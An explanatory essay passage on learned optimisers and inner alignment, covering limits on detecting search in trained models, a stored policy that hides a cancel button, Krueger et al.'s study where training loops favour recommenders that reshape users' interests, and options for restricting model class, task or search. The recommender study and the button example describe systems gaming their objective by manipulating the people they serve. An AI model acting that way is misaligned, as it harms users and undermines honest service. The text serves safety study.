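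Another error is to assume that a learner is likely to produce an optimiser because its hypothesis space contains one. The space of bounded programs contains many planners, but the search over it still returns a straight line for the rent data. Estimating the likelihood requires evidence about the learner, such as its inductive bias, how easily training can reach a model that searches, or what researchers find in trained models. If inspectors examined 1,000 independently trained models and found no search in any, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%, provided the inspection never missed a case. If it missed half the cases, the limit would be about 0.6%. The studies of planning and search in trained networks examined far fewer models, so they can't support a limit this low.

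### Harm without an optimiser

A model that contains no optimiser can still be dangerous, because it may store the results of a search done elsewhere. Suppose a subscription service works out which of eight actions will keep customers paying longest in each of 10,000 situations, and stores the answers in a table. The table takes 30,000 bits and does no search. For a customer who wants to leave, the stored action may be to hide the cancel button. This affects the customer in the same way whether the search happens at that moment or happened a month earlier on another computer. If a regulator bans hiding the button, the table can't find another way to keep customers, but the company can recompute the table.

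Retraining can cause a similar problem even if nobody intends it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can become more accurate by making better predictions or by changing what they have to predict. For instance, a news recommender could predict clicks more easily if its users all had the same interests.

In their simplest test, which has no users, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Whenever its prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second adds 0.25 to the error on the second but removes the error of 1 on the first, so the total falls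 to 1.25. Ordinary training doesn't find this strategy, because it adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error.

The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many models in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Models that had made the next round easier tended to score better, so the loop copied them. With large populations, the models often ended up making the inaccurate prediction that reduced later errors. Removing the outer loop doesn't always prevent this kind of trade-off. In a related test, a standard reinforcement learning method meant to count only immediate rewards still sacrificed them for later ones in three of five runs.

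The simulated recommender was a one-layer network. Showing a user an article raised that user's interest in its topic, and users who saw less of what they liked used the service less. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the user base had typically collapsed to a single type. Compared at the same level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

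Krueger and colleagues built these effects on users into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much real recommenders change people. But it is good evidence that a loop scored only on accuracy can favour changing users, even when each recommendation comes from a tiny network that does no planning. The loop is the optimiser here, so someone who assessed only the network would miss it.

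Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each model between separate copies of the environment, so that it wouldn't benefit from its own earlier effects. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well for the recommender. Training offline on fixed records is another common approach, but they consider it potentially brittle because a later change to the training method could reveal the incentive again. Anyone assessing a system that retrains should therefore check what the training loop scores and over what period, and check again whenever the method changes.

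### Restricting the class, the task or the search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* suggests that developers might not have to solve the inner alignment problem if they could prevent mesa-optimisers from arising. One way is to use a simpler hypothesis class. For some tasks, this sacrifices little performance. A bank that replaces boosted trees with a 50-feature logistic regression may lose some accuracy, but an auditor can read all 51 weights. For open-ended conversation or programming, however, no known simple class performs nearly as well as a large network. A simple class also doesn't reduce any risk from retraining loops or software that selects among the model's outputs.

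Developers can instead keep a large network and give it a narrow task. In the earlier toy model of training, search adds little when a model faces only a few situations. A narrow task also limits the damage an optimiser could do. A model that sorts invoices into 20 categories can convey at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits per invoice, which leaves it little room to carry out a plan. But this protection lasts only as long as people use the model just for invoices, because the network's hypothesis space can still contain optimisers.

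Narrow tools would be a poor substitute for general agents in some workplaces. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The trades were hypothetical and OpenAI sells such agents, but the answers suggest that giving them up would be a large loss.

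A third option is to write the search by hand and train only the parts that predict or score. TreeQN, which the 2019 paper gives as an example of an optimiser by design, runs a tree search over a learned representation of its environment. Developers can see and limit how many plans such a system compares. There is also less need for the learned parts to perform a search of their own, though they still might develop one.

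But a powerful hard-coded search tends to pick plans that the learned score overrates. If 1,024 plans are equally good and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the winning score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. Comparing more plans increases this error. Hard-coded search therefore helps when the main worry is an unknown search procedure, but it can increase the risk when the score is unreliable.

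The argument for restricting the hypothesis space is that it can work without anyone inspecting the trained model. A proof about logistic regression covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that training has never produced. Inspection doesn't provide this guarantee, especially for frontier models.

The argument against restricting the hypothesis space is that it reduces usefulness least in applications like credit scoring, where hidden goals were never much of a concern. General agents would lose the most, because their value comes from handling new situations with many steps and tools. If only one company restricted its agents, it might also lose customers to competitors, which would reduce the safety benefit.

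For ordinary prediction tasks, developers should use the simplest hypothesis class that performs well, because the loss of accuracy is often small and the model is easier to check. For general agents, limiting tools, permissions and influence over retraining seems more promising than limiting the hypothesis class. These limits reduce what a harmful search could do even if nobody can detect it. They also reduce capability, since an agent that can't run code can't do much of the work that OpenAI's researchers value it for.
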